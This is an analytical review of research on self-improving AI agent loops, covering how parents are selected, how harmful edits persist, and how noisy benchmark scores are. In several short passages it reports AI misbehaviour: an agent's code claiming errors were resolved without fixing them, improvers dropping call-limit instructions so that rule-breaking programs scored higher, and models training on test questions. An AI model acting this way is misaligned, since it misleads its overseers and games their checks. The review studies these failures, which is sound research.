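Wang and colleagues don't give confidence intervals, and some of the trees were probably very small. SICA tests every new agent on all the tasks, and its SWE-bench run broke down after 360 evaluations, which is enough to test six agents, at most five of which could have had descendants. With five data points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.444 runs from about −0.72 to 0.95. HGM tests an agent on one task at a time, and its rule for adding new agents allows about 55 agents in 800 evaluations.

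The SICA and DGM columns also use the same predictor, the agent's own score, but the two searches grew different trees and gave their agents different numbers of tests. Their weighted correlations on SWE-bench differ by 0.16, which gives some idea of how much these correlations vary for reasons unrelated to the predictor.

Noise in the scores lowers the correlations too. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variation that reflects true differences, and random error shrinks a correlation according to

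observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the predictor × reliability of the target)

A true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.42 if both measures have a reliability of 0.6. Pooling many results, as HGM does, makes the predictor more reliable. If pooling raised its reliability to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the correlation would appear as 0.51. The unweighted SWE-bench figures for the DGM and HGM are close to 0.42 and 0.51. Part of HGM's lead may therefore come from averaging out noise, and testing each agent more often might narrow the gap.

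The definition of empirical CMP can also make it correlate negatively with agents' own scores when a loop is working. Empirical CMP can never rise from parent to child, because every descendant of the child is also a descendant of the parent, but scores usually do rise in a working loop. In a lineage that scores 40, 50, 55 and 52, the first three agents have empirical CMPs of 55, 55 and 52. These have a correlation of −0.76 with the agents' own scores, even though the lineage gained 15 points before losing three.

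Older agents also have more descendants, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If every descendant truly scores 45% and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the best of five measured scores averages 52% and the best of 20 averages 56%.

Other effects raise the correlations. A child inherits most of its parent's code, so a strong parent tends to have strong descendants even if it is no better than others at rewriting. In the two-skill model, suppose the task score a and the change per round b are unrelated and equally spread out. The score three rounds later is a + 3b, which still has a correlation of 0.32 with a. High scorers also become parents more often in both SICA and the DGM, which gives them larger clades.

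The correlations are good evidence that a high score was an unreliable sign of a strong lineage in these runs, which is reason enough to doubt picking parents by score alone. It is much less certain how closely task skill and self-improvement skill are related, because the biases run in both directions and nobody has measured their sizes. A cleaner test would take agents of the same age, give each the same number of further rounds, and run every test many times. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a follow-up that evolves agents along with their evaluators, uses a baseline called HGM-H, but comparing search methods can't show what an agent's own score predicts.

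### Giving two improvers the same start

Even an exact CMP value wouldn't show why a lineage did well. An agent may have strong descendants because it is good at rewriting code, or because its own code has obvious flaws that any rewriter could fix. The reason hardly matters for choosing the next parent, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a system has become better at improving itself.

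Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show that a single run can't separate these explanations if each improver works only on its own starting state. They write g(s, I) for the expected gain when improver I works on a system in state s. A later improver I′ is better than I at state s if g(s, I′) > g(s, I). An ordinary run can't test this directly because it tries the first improver only on the first state, the second only on the second state, and so on.

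In the paper's example, states A and B both score zero, but any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the loop passes through A early and B late, the later improver appears 0.7 better than the earlier one, although both improvers are equally good. Matching the states by score doesn't correct this error, and neither does collecting more runs of the same kind.

A swap test solves this problem by giving the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and budget, then comparing their successors. The DGM's frozen-rewriter ablation shows the value of letting the rewriter change over a whole run. It isn't a swap test, because the two searches soon reach different agents and then improve those.

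Chen and colleagues examined research that uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in its title or abstract. Among 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four ran the stricter test of starting an earlier and a later improver from identical material with matched budgets. Classifying these designs takes judgement, and two independent codings agreed on the design for 81% of the studies.

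### Transferring the meta agent

*Hyperagents* includes an experiment that comes close to a swap test, because its system, DGM-H, keeps the improver and the thing it improves in separate parts of the program. A task agent does the tasks, and a meta agent rewrites the code. Both belong to one editable program, called a hyperagent, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. DGM-H retains the DGM's archive.

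The motivation is that the DGM's assumption that better task skill brings better self-improvement skill fails outside coding. Learning to write better poems need not make an agent better at editing its own code. Even within coding, the fixed prompt used to propose features limits what an agent can learn about self-improvement.

The researchers repeated the frozen-rewriter ablation on paper review and robotics, with five runs of each version. In paper review, an agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The median test score in paper review was 0.710 with an editable meta agent and 0.0 with a frozen one. In robotics, the medians were 0.372 and 0.213, respectively.

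To measure self-improvement skill separately, *Hyperagents* defines improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M gets a starting task agent A and may produce up to k new task agents from A and its descendants. M itself stays fixed throughout. Then

imp@k = (score of the best task agent produced) − (score of A)

The best agent is chosen using a validation set, and both scores come from separate test tasks. If A scores 0.20 and the chosen descendant scores 0.45, imp@k is the difference, 0.25.

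The researchers tested the systems in a domain that was new to all of them, grading solutions to mathematics Olympiad problems, with expert human grades as the standard. They took one hyperagent from each of five earlier runs on paper review and robotics, and gave each 50 attempts to produce a good grader. To see which part was responsible for the benefit, they undid the past code changes in each hyperagent that affected either the task agent or the meta agent.

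| Part transferred | imp@50 in the five runs, lowest to highest | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Every run with a transferred meta agent did far better than every run with no transferred agent, and adding the transferred task agent made no visible difference. This is the clearest evidence so far that a self-improvement loop can produce a better improver, and that skill at improving agents can be separate from skill at the original tasks.

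The size of the improvement is harder to determine. The starting grader scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, so the imp@50 of 0.62 includes the gain from fixing the format, which could account for most of the improvement. One run with only the task agent transferred reached 0.56, while two others stayed at zero. This would make sense if the scores depended heavily on whether the meta agent found the formatting problem. The original meta agent was also a weak baseline, since its entire instruction was to modify any part of the codebase at a given location.

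The choice of hyperagents matters too. The researchers didn't take the ones with the highest task scores. They chose those whose descendants had improved the most, using a growth score

G(i) = the average, over all descendants j of i, of (score of j − score of i) × 0.6^d

where d is the number of generations between i and j. If an agent scores 0.50, its child 0.55 and its grandchild 0.60, its growth score is (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.36)/2 = 0.033. (The actual selection required at least three descendants.) So the experiment shows that good improvers existed in the archive and that their descendants' gains helped to find them. It leaves open whether choosing by task score would have found them as well.

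The same test on agents from the DGM gave an imp@50 of 0.0. Those agents came from a version that had reached 0.590 on paper review after the researchers adapted its fixed prompt by hand. A large gain in task skill therefore brought no measurable skill at improving a grader. The comparison with DGM-H is not quite fair, though, because the DGM agents still had to follow a fixed procedure for proposing changes, while the hyperagents could choose their own.

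The advantage of the transferred hyperagents shrank when both groups could keep improving themselves. After 200 rounds of full self-modification on the grading task, runs starting from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, against 0.610 for those starting from the original agent. The difference was not statistically significant, but five runs per group are enough to detect only large effects. A human-designed grader scored 0.670 on the same test, so there may also have been little room left to improve. *Hyperagents* does not claim self-acceleration, and notes that the underlying models, the tasks and the main search rules stayed fixed.

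The meta agents' code shows some of what they had learned. Several kept a record of scores across generations, and one tracker compared the average of the last five results with the average of the five before. Another stored notes about what had gone wrong. Accuracy on paper review fell from 61% in generation 64 to 52% in generation 66, when the agent was accepting 94% of papers. According to the note, generation 65 had overcorrected, and the next edit set stricter criteria for rejection. A meta agent that keeps such notes can respond to a drop between rounds, whereas the STOP seed improver has no record that a drop occurred.

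Code that looks like a self-improvement skill doesn't always work as one. Wang and colleagues describe one HGM agent as making several self-modifications in a single step, but part of its error-handling code only lists the repairs it "would attempt" and then reports the errors as resolved. Reading the code is therefore a poor substitute for a test such as imp@k.

### Agents that keep their first strategy

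A research agent can also get better at one part of self-improvement and not another. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that retrain language models and separated their skill into execution and strategy. Execution means making a chosen plan work, for instance by fixing bugs and adjusting settings. Strategy means choosing the training algorithm, the data source and the order of training stages, and changing that choice when the results are poor.

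They split the distance between a run's best score and the best possible score accordingly. If V* is the best score that any strategy could reach, V*(s₁) the best that the agent's first strategy s₁ could reach, and V the score it actually got, then for a run that never changes strategy

V* − V = (V* − V*(s₁)) + (V*(s₁) − V)

Suppose the best strategy could reach 80, the agent's first strategy could reach 65, and the run ends at 60. Better execution can recover at most 5 of the missing 20 points. The agent can recover the other 15 only by changing its strategy.

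Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 runs in which an agent had ten hours on one processor to train a small model. The agents improved their models on all seven benchmarks, but they changed strategy between consecutive training experiments in only 74 of 3,557 cases (2.1%). Their first choice of strategy also depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually began by updating all of the model's weights on example answers, while Codex CLI usually updated only a small part of them.

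An agent can reasonably stick with one strategy if it is the best available, so the researchers tried to find out what would make an agent switch. They gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice, and a second agent that diagnosed its results. The average score over three benchmarks rose from 33.3% to 48.6%. Claude Code adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of the 21 about strategy. On a programming benchmark, Claude Code wrote a script for reinforcement learning, as the second agent had suggested, but never ran it.

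The better-equipped agent's willingness to reconsider a strategy had not changed, although its final score alone would make it look much better at improving models. A loop built on such an agent would probably gain quickly and then level off or slip back. When a human reviewer persuaded the agent to start with reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, the run's score peaked early and later versions never matched the peak. The agent kept adjusting settings and repeating attempts that its journal listed as failures.

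Telling the agent to switch strategies partway through worked better. The researchers took one finished run per benchmark, restarted it from an intermediate point, and told the agent to try a specific alternative. With the same remaining budget, the redirected run beat the original on all three benchmarks, including by 17.44 points on a set of school mathematics problems. When the researchers asked the agent to reconsider without naming an alternative, it reaffirmed its existing strategy every time.

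Each of these comparisons uses one run per benchmark, and the researchers chose both the moment and the alternative. Scores from full runs of the unaided agent on the school problems had a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so the size of the largest gain is uncertain, though sharing the first part of the run should reduce that variation. The agents were also training a separate small model, not their own successor. In preliminary tests, newer models including Opus 5 and Fable 5 either varied widely between runs or trained on the test questions, and Lim and colleagues left them out. It is therefore unclear whether those models change strategy more readily.

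## How a harmful edit carries over into later rounds

A human programmer who makes a bad change to a program is no worse at fixing it afterwards. A self-improving system can be, because the program that received the bad edit also writes the next version. In the two-skill model, such an edit lowers b as well as a. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a failed attempt at improvement "can lead to further deterioration".

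A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a healthy version produces a damaged child with probability f, and a damaged version produces a repaired child with probability r. If each child replaces its parent, the share of rounds that the system spends damaged is, in the long run,

f/(f + r)

Suppose each round has a 10% chance of damaging a working system. If an outside programmer has a 50% chance of repairing the damage in each later round, the system is damaged in 0.1/0.6 = 17% of rounds over the long run. If the damaged version has to repair itself and has only a 10% chance of succeeding, the share rises to 0.1/0.2 = 50%, even though the chance of a harmful edit is still 10%. This calculation probably underestimates the share in real loops, since a damaged version may also be more likely to break something else.

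### Damage in the weaker STOP runs

On the parity puzzle, the seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4. The GPT-4 score was lower mainly because GPT-4 wrote more elaborate solvers that ran out of time, including one that trained a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. But the mean score with GPT-3.5 fell once self-improvement began.

One cause was the edit that replaced strings at random and corrupted the improver's own code. The corrupted improver then has to improve itself. In the earlier illustration, a fifty-line improver stayed intact through one pass 36% of the time. It would stay intact through three passes only 5% of the time, unless the loop found an undamaged candidate to choose instead.

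The scaffold that accidentally returned its input unchanged caused a different failure. Its r in the formula above is zero, so the score stops falling, but it can't recover because STOP has no earlier version to go back to.

Mixtral, an open model, was poor at improving parity solutions, but its scores fell more gradually than GPT-3.5's. Zelikman and colleagues attributed this partly to its small edits, which were mostly harmless changes such as rewording the prompt, improving the documentation or storing results for reuse. A weak model does less damage when its edits are small, so the speed of a decline depends on the size of the edits as well as on how many go wrong.

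Some harmful edits are deletions. In an early design, the seed improver's prompt stated the limits on how many calls a program could make. Later versions often left these instructions out for "simplification", and programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the loop favoured them. Once the instructions were gone, later versions couldn't recover them from the code. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the utility, which the improver receives each time it runs and can't edit.

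### Versions that can no longer edit code

A harmful edit does the most damage when it leaves an agent unable to edit code at all. The DGM checks for this by giving each new agent ten software tasks before admitting it to the archive.

Even in the DGM's main run, only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. If every new agent replaced its parent without a check, and each had the same chance of working, a line of agents would survive five rounds about 3.5% of the time.

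A check like this detects only total failure, so an agent can pass it while being much worse than its parent. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) describes a loop that accepts any new scaffold able to complete a trial run with a mock model, without comparing scores. The same language model uses the scaffold to attempt 60 tasks from five benchmarks, then to read the records and rewrite the scaffold. After five rounds, three of the four models tested scored 1.9 to 5.3 points higher on held-out tasks than with the 49-line seed scaffold, but the fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 46.5% to 37.2%.

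### Repairs that make things worse

Luna's decline began with a sensible edit in the first round. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can accept, so Luna added code that deletes old messages when the history gets too long. The code always kept the system prompt and the task description, but it could delete other messages, including the user's requests in tasks with a simulated user. When that happened, the model would inspect its surroundings repeatedly until time ran out.

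Luna attributed the longer runs to the model repeating useless attempts, so over the next three rounds it cut the history kept after a deletion from 480,000 characters to 48,000. But earlier deletions had caused the longer runs, and each further cut made the problem worse. By the end, 31% of runs timed out, up from 6% with the seed.

The scaffold may also have made Luna's diagnosis worse. Luna edited the scaffold while running on it, so the same deletion rule applied when Luna read the run records. Its five editing sessions took in a total of 2.5 million tokens, against at least 6.9 million in each run of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. That fits with Luna having seen less of the evidence, but a weaker model might read less anyway. Xu attributes the mistake to Luna's interpretation.

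Sol made a similar mistake in one of its three runs, with an edit that deleted messages containing bank customers' requests. Its score on the banking benchmark fell below the seed's, but its average over all five benchmarks still rose. A harmful edit can therefore persist in a version that is better overall, hidden by the average score.

A correction can also overshoot, as the acceptance rates in the *Hyperagents* paper-review log show.

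| Generation | Accuracy | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 63% | 25% |
| 64 | 61% | 53% |
| 66 | 52% | 94% |

According to the log, generation 55 was too harsh and generation 64 was the best balanced. Generation 65 then overcorrected. The accuracy figures for each group of papers imply that the conference accepted about half the papers in the set, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would score about 50%. With around 100 papers, chance could explain part of a nine-point fall in accuracy, but not a jump in the acceptance rate from 53% to 94%.

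The next edit told the agent to reject borderline papers and aimed for a rejection rate of 55% to 65%. This could have overshot again in the other direction, but the log included the acceptance rate as well as the accuracy, so the meta agent could tell which way to correct.

### Components that get in the way

An edit can work as intended and still lower performance if the language model does better without it. Robeyns and colleagues suspect this happened when they ran SICA on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In these runs, SICA combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a helper agent that used o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Over the rounds, SICA added components such as a symbolic calculator and a procedure for systematic mathematical reasoning.

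On its own, o3-mini averaged 83% (87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA), while the whole system averaged 76%. In many runs, the main agent simply passed the question to the helper. Robeyns and colleagues suggest that crude components meant to induce reasoning, like those added in rounds 4 and 6, may have interrupted the reasoning that o3-mini would have done anyway.

This is plausible but unproven. Before the first edit, the system already had other code and another model around o3-mini, so the added components can't explain the whole seven-point gap. SICA also stops work on a problem after five minutes, which could keep it from solving some of them. Removing the components one at a time, with everything else fixed, would be a better test.

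A bad idea can also carry over in SICA after the agent goes back to an earlier version and its code is gone, because the agent reads a record of past versions before choosing its next change. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones. A run that began with a poor suggestion, such as caching open files, often produced variations of it later.

### A single line compared with an archive

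Returning to an earlier version usually keeps a harmful edit out of later versions' code. In SICA's coding run, the score on SWE-bench fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then rose to 53% in round 14. Version 14 was probably written by version 12, because SICA uses the best version so far to write the next one. With the four benchmarks weighted equally, SICA's formula gives version 12 a utility of about 0.67 and version 13 about 0.63. In STOP, version 13 would have been used to write version 14.

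Over 80 rounds, the DGM's main run gained 30 points on SWE-bench and 24 on Polyglot. The Polyglot figure comes from the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, which is the better estimate of the gain because most of those tasks were not used to choose the agent.

The variant that always built on the latest working version gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. It still rejected agents that couldn't edit code, but it didn't reject agents that edited code badly. Zhang and colleagues say that one poor modification made later improvements harder.

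An archive lets the search recover from harmful edits and explore several branches. The variant that always builds on the best agent so far can also recover, but it explores few branches. On SWE-bench, this variant closes 16.7 points of the 27-point gap between the latest-version rule and the full DGM, and on Polyglot it closes 16 of 24 points. So roughly two-thirds of the archive's advantage may come from not having to build on a bad version.

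These are mostly single runs, so the split is rough. The budgets also differed. Over 80 rounds each, the main run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the run without an archive cost about $10,000, partly because the DGM tests its strongest agents on more tasks.

*Hyperagents* repeated the comparison outside coding, with five runs of each version and 100 rounds per run. Without an archive, each new agent automatically replaced the one before it.

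| Median test score (95% interval) | Starting agent | Without archive | With archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) |
| Robotics | 0.060 | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

The differences are statistically significant in both domains. The wide intervals for the version without an archive suggest that a few runs did fairly well while others made no progress, as one would expect if a single bad edit can determine how the rest of the run goes.

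The starting agent, however, scored 0.0 on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so a median of 0.0 may mean that most runs never fixed the format, not that they improved and then collapsed. The scoring rules also exaggerated the damage. An agent that failed the first small test in either domain received a zero for all the remaining tasks in both, so a broken reward function in robotics could wipe out a good score in paper review.

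### Whether a fall can be useful

Zhang and colleagues argue that some versions that score below their parents are worth keeping. Suppose an agent scores 40% and rewrites its tool for editing files. The new design adds 5 points, but a bug takes away 8, so the child scores 37%. If a later edit fixes the bug, the score rises to 45%. A rule that accepts only higher scores would reject the child, and the agent could then gain the new design only from an edit that was right the first time.

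The DGM's best agent replaced whole-file editing with more precise tools. Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature performed very differently, and they cite the dips at iterations 4 and 56 as examples of useful drops in performance.

Those dips could be partly or entirely noise. The DGM tested most agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks, so each task is worth 1.7 points. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of solving each task, its score would have a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/60), or 5.9 points, and the difference between parent and child would have a standard error of 8.4 points. Repeated runs on the same tasks should vary less than this, because some tasks are almost always solved and others almost never. Still, a dip of a few tasks would be weak evidence that the child was worse than its parent.

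Even a lineage that never truly fell would probably show some dips. Suppose each of eight steps brings a true gain of 3.75 points, for a total of 30, the same as the DGM's. If random variation in the measured difference between parent and child has a standard deviation of 6 points, each step has about a 27% chance of showing a fall. The lineage would then show about two dips on average, as many as the DGM's winning lineage did.

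The later dip could also have occurred because a parent and its child were tested on different sets of tasks. Agents that scored above 40% and ranked among the top two were tested on 140 more tasks, including 22 from Astropy, a software project that did not appear in the first 60. If the parent was scored on all 200 tasks and the child on only the first 60, the child could score lower without being any worse.

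Retesting both agents and their parents many times on the same tasks would show whether the dips were noise. If they were, they would not support the idea that worse versions make good stepping stones. The archive would still have been useful, because it kept two good agents that had scored low by chance.

### How quickly agents repair damage

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes GEA, a system that evolves agents in groups that share their code changes and test records. In five trials, the researchers put bugs into agents by hand and counted how many rounds the agents took to fix them.

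| | Rounds to repair, by trial | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-style agent working alone | 5, 4, 5, 6, 5 | 5.0 |
| GEA agent paired with a bug-free agent | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 1.4 |

If the chance of repair, r, is the same every round, these means correspond to an r of 20% for the lone agent and 71% for the paired agent. With damage in 10% of rounds, as before, the lone agent would spend a third of its time damaged and the paired agent about 12%.

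The comparison favours GEA by design, because its faulty agent could learn from a working agent from the same parent group. It is best read as measuring how much a working relative helps. An archive also stores working relatives, but a DGM agent sees only its own history when it edits itself. Bugs that researchers insert are also probably easier to spot than a fault like Luna's, which looked like a different problem.

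Recognising that something is wrong may be harder than fixing it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested repairs on programs for the video game *Seaquest* after various changes had made them fail. Three changes caused nearly all the failures, leaving the programs with 1%, 2% and 14% of their original performance. After a call for repair, they reached at least 68%, 94% and 73%. An alert saying only that something was wrong worked about as well as a detailed report from the running program. A self-improvement loop that never compares a child with its parent produces no such alert.

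The kind of evidence matters more when the fault lies in the agent itself. In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), researchers planted bugs in a tool-using agent and told the editing model which part of the code to change, which a real loop would have to find for itself. The model's edits fixed 90% of the test items that the bug had broken when it also saw a relevant failure, compared with 26% when it saw a failure of a different kind.

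The targeted edits also broke about 5% of the answers that had been correct. At that rate, an agent that solves 60 out of 100 tasks loses three per edit, so an edit that fixes only two others leaves it worse off. Rewriting the whole agent broke only 0.3% of correct answers, but it achieved less, and 186 of the 357 working rewrites reproduced the agent exactly.

In Xu's loop, when an editing session fails, the current version of the scaffold gets one attempt to fix the cause. If that fails too, the previous version takes over the repair. The main experiments needed only the first step. GLM-5.3-Flash had written a test script that never finished, and its own scaffold fixed the problem by adding a time limit to commands. This repair process wouldn't have helped Luna, because all of its editing sessions produced scaffolds that passed the check.

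## How far random model behaviour moves a measured score

An agent can score lower when it repeats a test, even if its code hasn't changed. Zelikman and colleagues gave this as one of two reasons for falls in score within a single run of STOP. To judge whether a fall between two rounds reflects a real decline, we need to know how large these chance swings usually are.

### Random choices and rounding errors

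A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance. STOP relies on this randomness to get different candidates when its seed improver sends the same prompt several times.

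A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. This happens because the model adds up many numbers for each token, and computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

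The resulting differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model choosing between "know" and "have". On one setup the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have". On another they were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to the way a graphics chip schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives identical results. It identifies server load as the main cause. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

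The AI company tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, which were all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that does its sums in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. That software took 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test with a smaller model, and only whoever runs the server can install it.

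Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding moves scores by testing four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation in the 16-bit format was only 1.0 points. Part of this difference comes from test size, because the AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. Scores should vary less in a self-improvement loop that stays on the same machines.

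### Early differences in long runs

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, and an agent's input also includes the output of every command it runs. One early difference can therefore change everything that follows.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of an agent on a task from Django, a framework for building websites. Both runs used temperature zero and began with the same 93 tokens. The first run continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

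One study combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 setups, and ran each setup ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs of the same setup was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the spread in any setup, and it lowered one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

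Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than these totals do. One setup solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. The total varies less because chance successes on some tasks partly offset chance failures on others.

The spread also depends on the model and the benchmark, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring it again instead of reusing a figure from elsewhere. It persists in newer models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and modify 32 web applications, includes three full repeats for several commercial models. The standard deviation of the grade was 0.004 for Anthropic's Fable 5 but about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The larger figure is half the smallest gap between tiers of models. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of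 a standard deviation, but a sixfold difference is large enough to take seriously.

### Changes outside the agent

A company that hosts a model can also change it without changing its name. Zelikman and colleagues used dated versions of OpenAI's models to make their results easier to reproduce. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) kept agent versions and model names constant over 584 runs, but they couldn't control which build of a model the host served or how it routed their requests. Their results include the effect of any changes in build or routing, and that effect can't be separated from other randomness.

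In a self-improvement loop, a silent update would affect every later version. If the host had switched to a slightly worse model halfway through the DGM's two-week run on SWE-bench, all later agents would have scored lower, and the archive would have made their edits look like the cause. Retesting an early agent would have exposed the problem, because its score would have fallen too.

The memory and processing power available during a test also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied both for the same agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Under strict limits, the system killed any program that briefly needed too much memory, and infrastructure errors occurred in 5.8% of cases. Without limits, they occurred in 0.5%, and the agent scored 6 points higher.

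Only part of that gain came from preventing crashes. Up to about three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use resource-intensive methods, such as installing large software libraries, so the test became easier. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

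Time limits can turn a slow connection into a failed task. SICA cancels an attempt after 300 seconds, and Robeyns and colleagues note that much of its early improvement came from faster file editing and lower costs. An agent that usually finishes in 280 seconds could fail the same task at a busy time of day. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day but didn't measure by how much. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench recalibrated its time, memory and processor limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

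Test environments can also drift when software they depend on changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) lists this among the ways benchmarks go wrong. The paper reports defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points, though the agents' ranking hardly changed.

Repeating a test averages out the model's random choices, but not the effects of a slow server or a broken software package if every repeat runs under the same conditions.

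### The standard error of a score

Suppose an agent has a probability p of solving a task, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The result is 1 − p above its average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The square root gives the binomial standard error:

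√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/60), or 6.3 percentage points. The score will fall within one standard error of its long-run average about two times in three.

This formula treats the tasks as a fresh random draw from a large pool. It shows how much the score would vary if someone picked 60 new tasks and ran the agent on them. But most loops test every version on the same tasks, and then the agent has a particular probability pᵢ of solving each task i. If the tasks stay fixed, the standard error from run to run is

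√(the sum, over all tasks, of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))/n

Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to this sum. If an agent always solves 15 of 60 tasks, never solves 27, and solves the other 18 half the time, it solves 24 on average, or 40%. The run-to-run error comes only from the 18 uncertain tasks and is √(18 × 0.25)/60, or 3.5 percentage points.

The rest of the binomial error comes from the choice of tasks. Variances add, although standard errors don't:

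| Source of variation | Variance (squared points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 27.5 | 5.2 |
| Run to run | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Both together | 40.0 | 6.3 |

Averaging four runs of the test would halve the run-to-run error to 1.8 points, but the 5.2 points of error from the choice of tasks would remain. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* illustrates this with Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose leaderboard gives each agent at least five tries per task. Despite these repeated tries, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring agents were within the noise when the analysis treated the 89 tasks as a sample.

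The run-to-run error is enough to judge whether an agent got worse on these 60 tasks. To judge whether it got worse at programming in general, the error estimate must also include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

Real benchmarks can have a larger number of tasks with uncertain outcomes than this example. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the same agent on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Some of the 15 may have uncertain outcomes too, since an agent with an 80% chance of passing a test would pass it five times in a row about a third of the time.

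In the SWE-bench experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, a setup that solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks had a binomial error of 2.2 points, but the measured standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points. For another setup, which solved 22.3%, the figures were 1.9 and 1.8. Across all the setups, the measured standard deviation ranged from about half the binomial error to nearly all of it, with a median of about 70%.

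### Comparing two versions on the same tasks

The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than either score's own error. If two versions both had the same task probabilities as in the 60-task example, the difference between their scores would have a run-to-run standard error of 5.0 points. A child that solved three fewer tasks than its parent would score only one standard error lower.

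When the two versions share their tasks, a paired comparison is usually more precise. It sets each task's result for the parent against the child's result on the same task, so a set of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores and largely drops out. What matters is how often the versions disagree. Let b be the number of tasks that only the child solved and c the number that only the parent solved. The change in score is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

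√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

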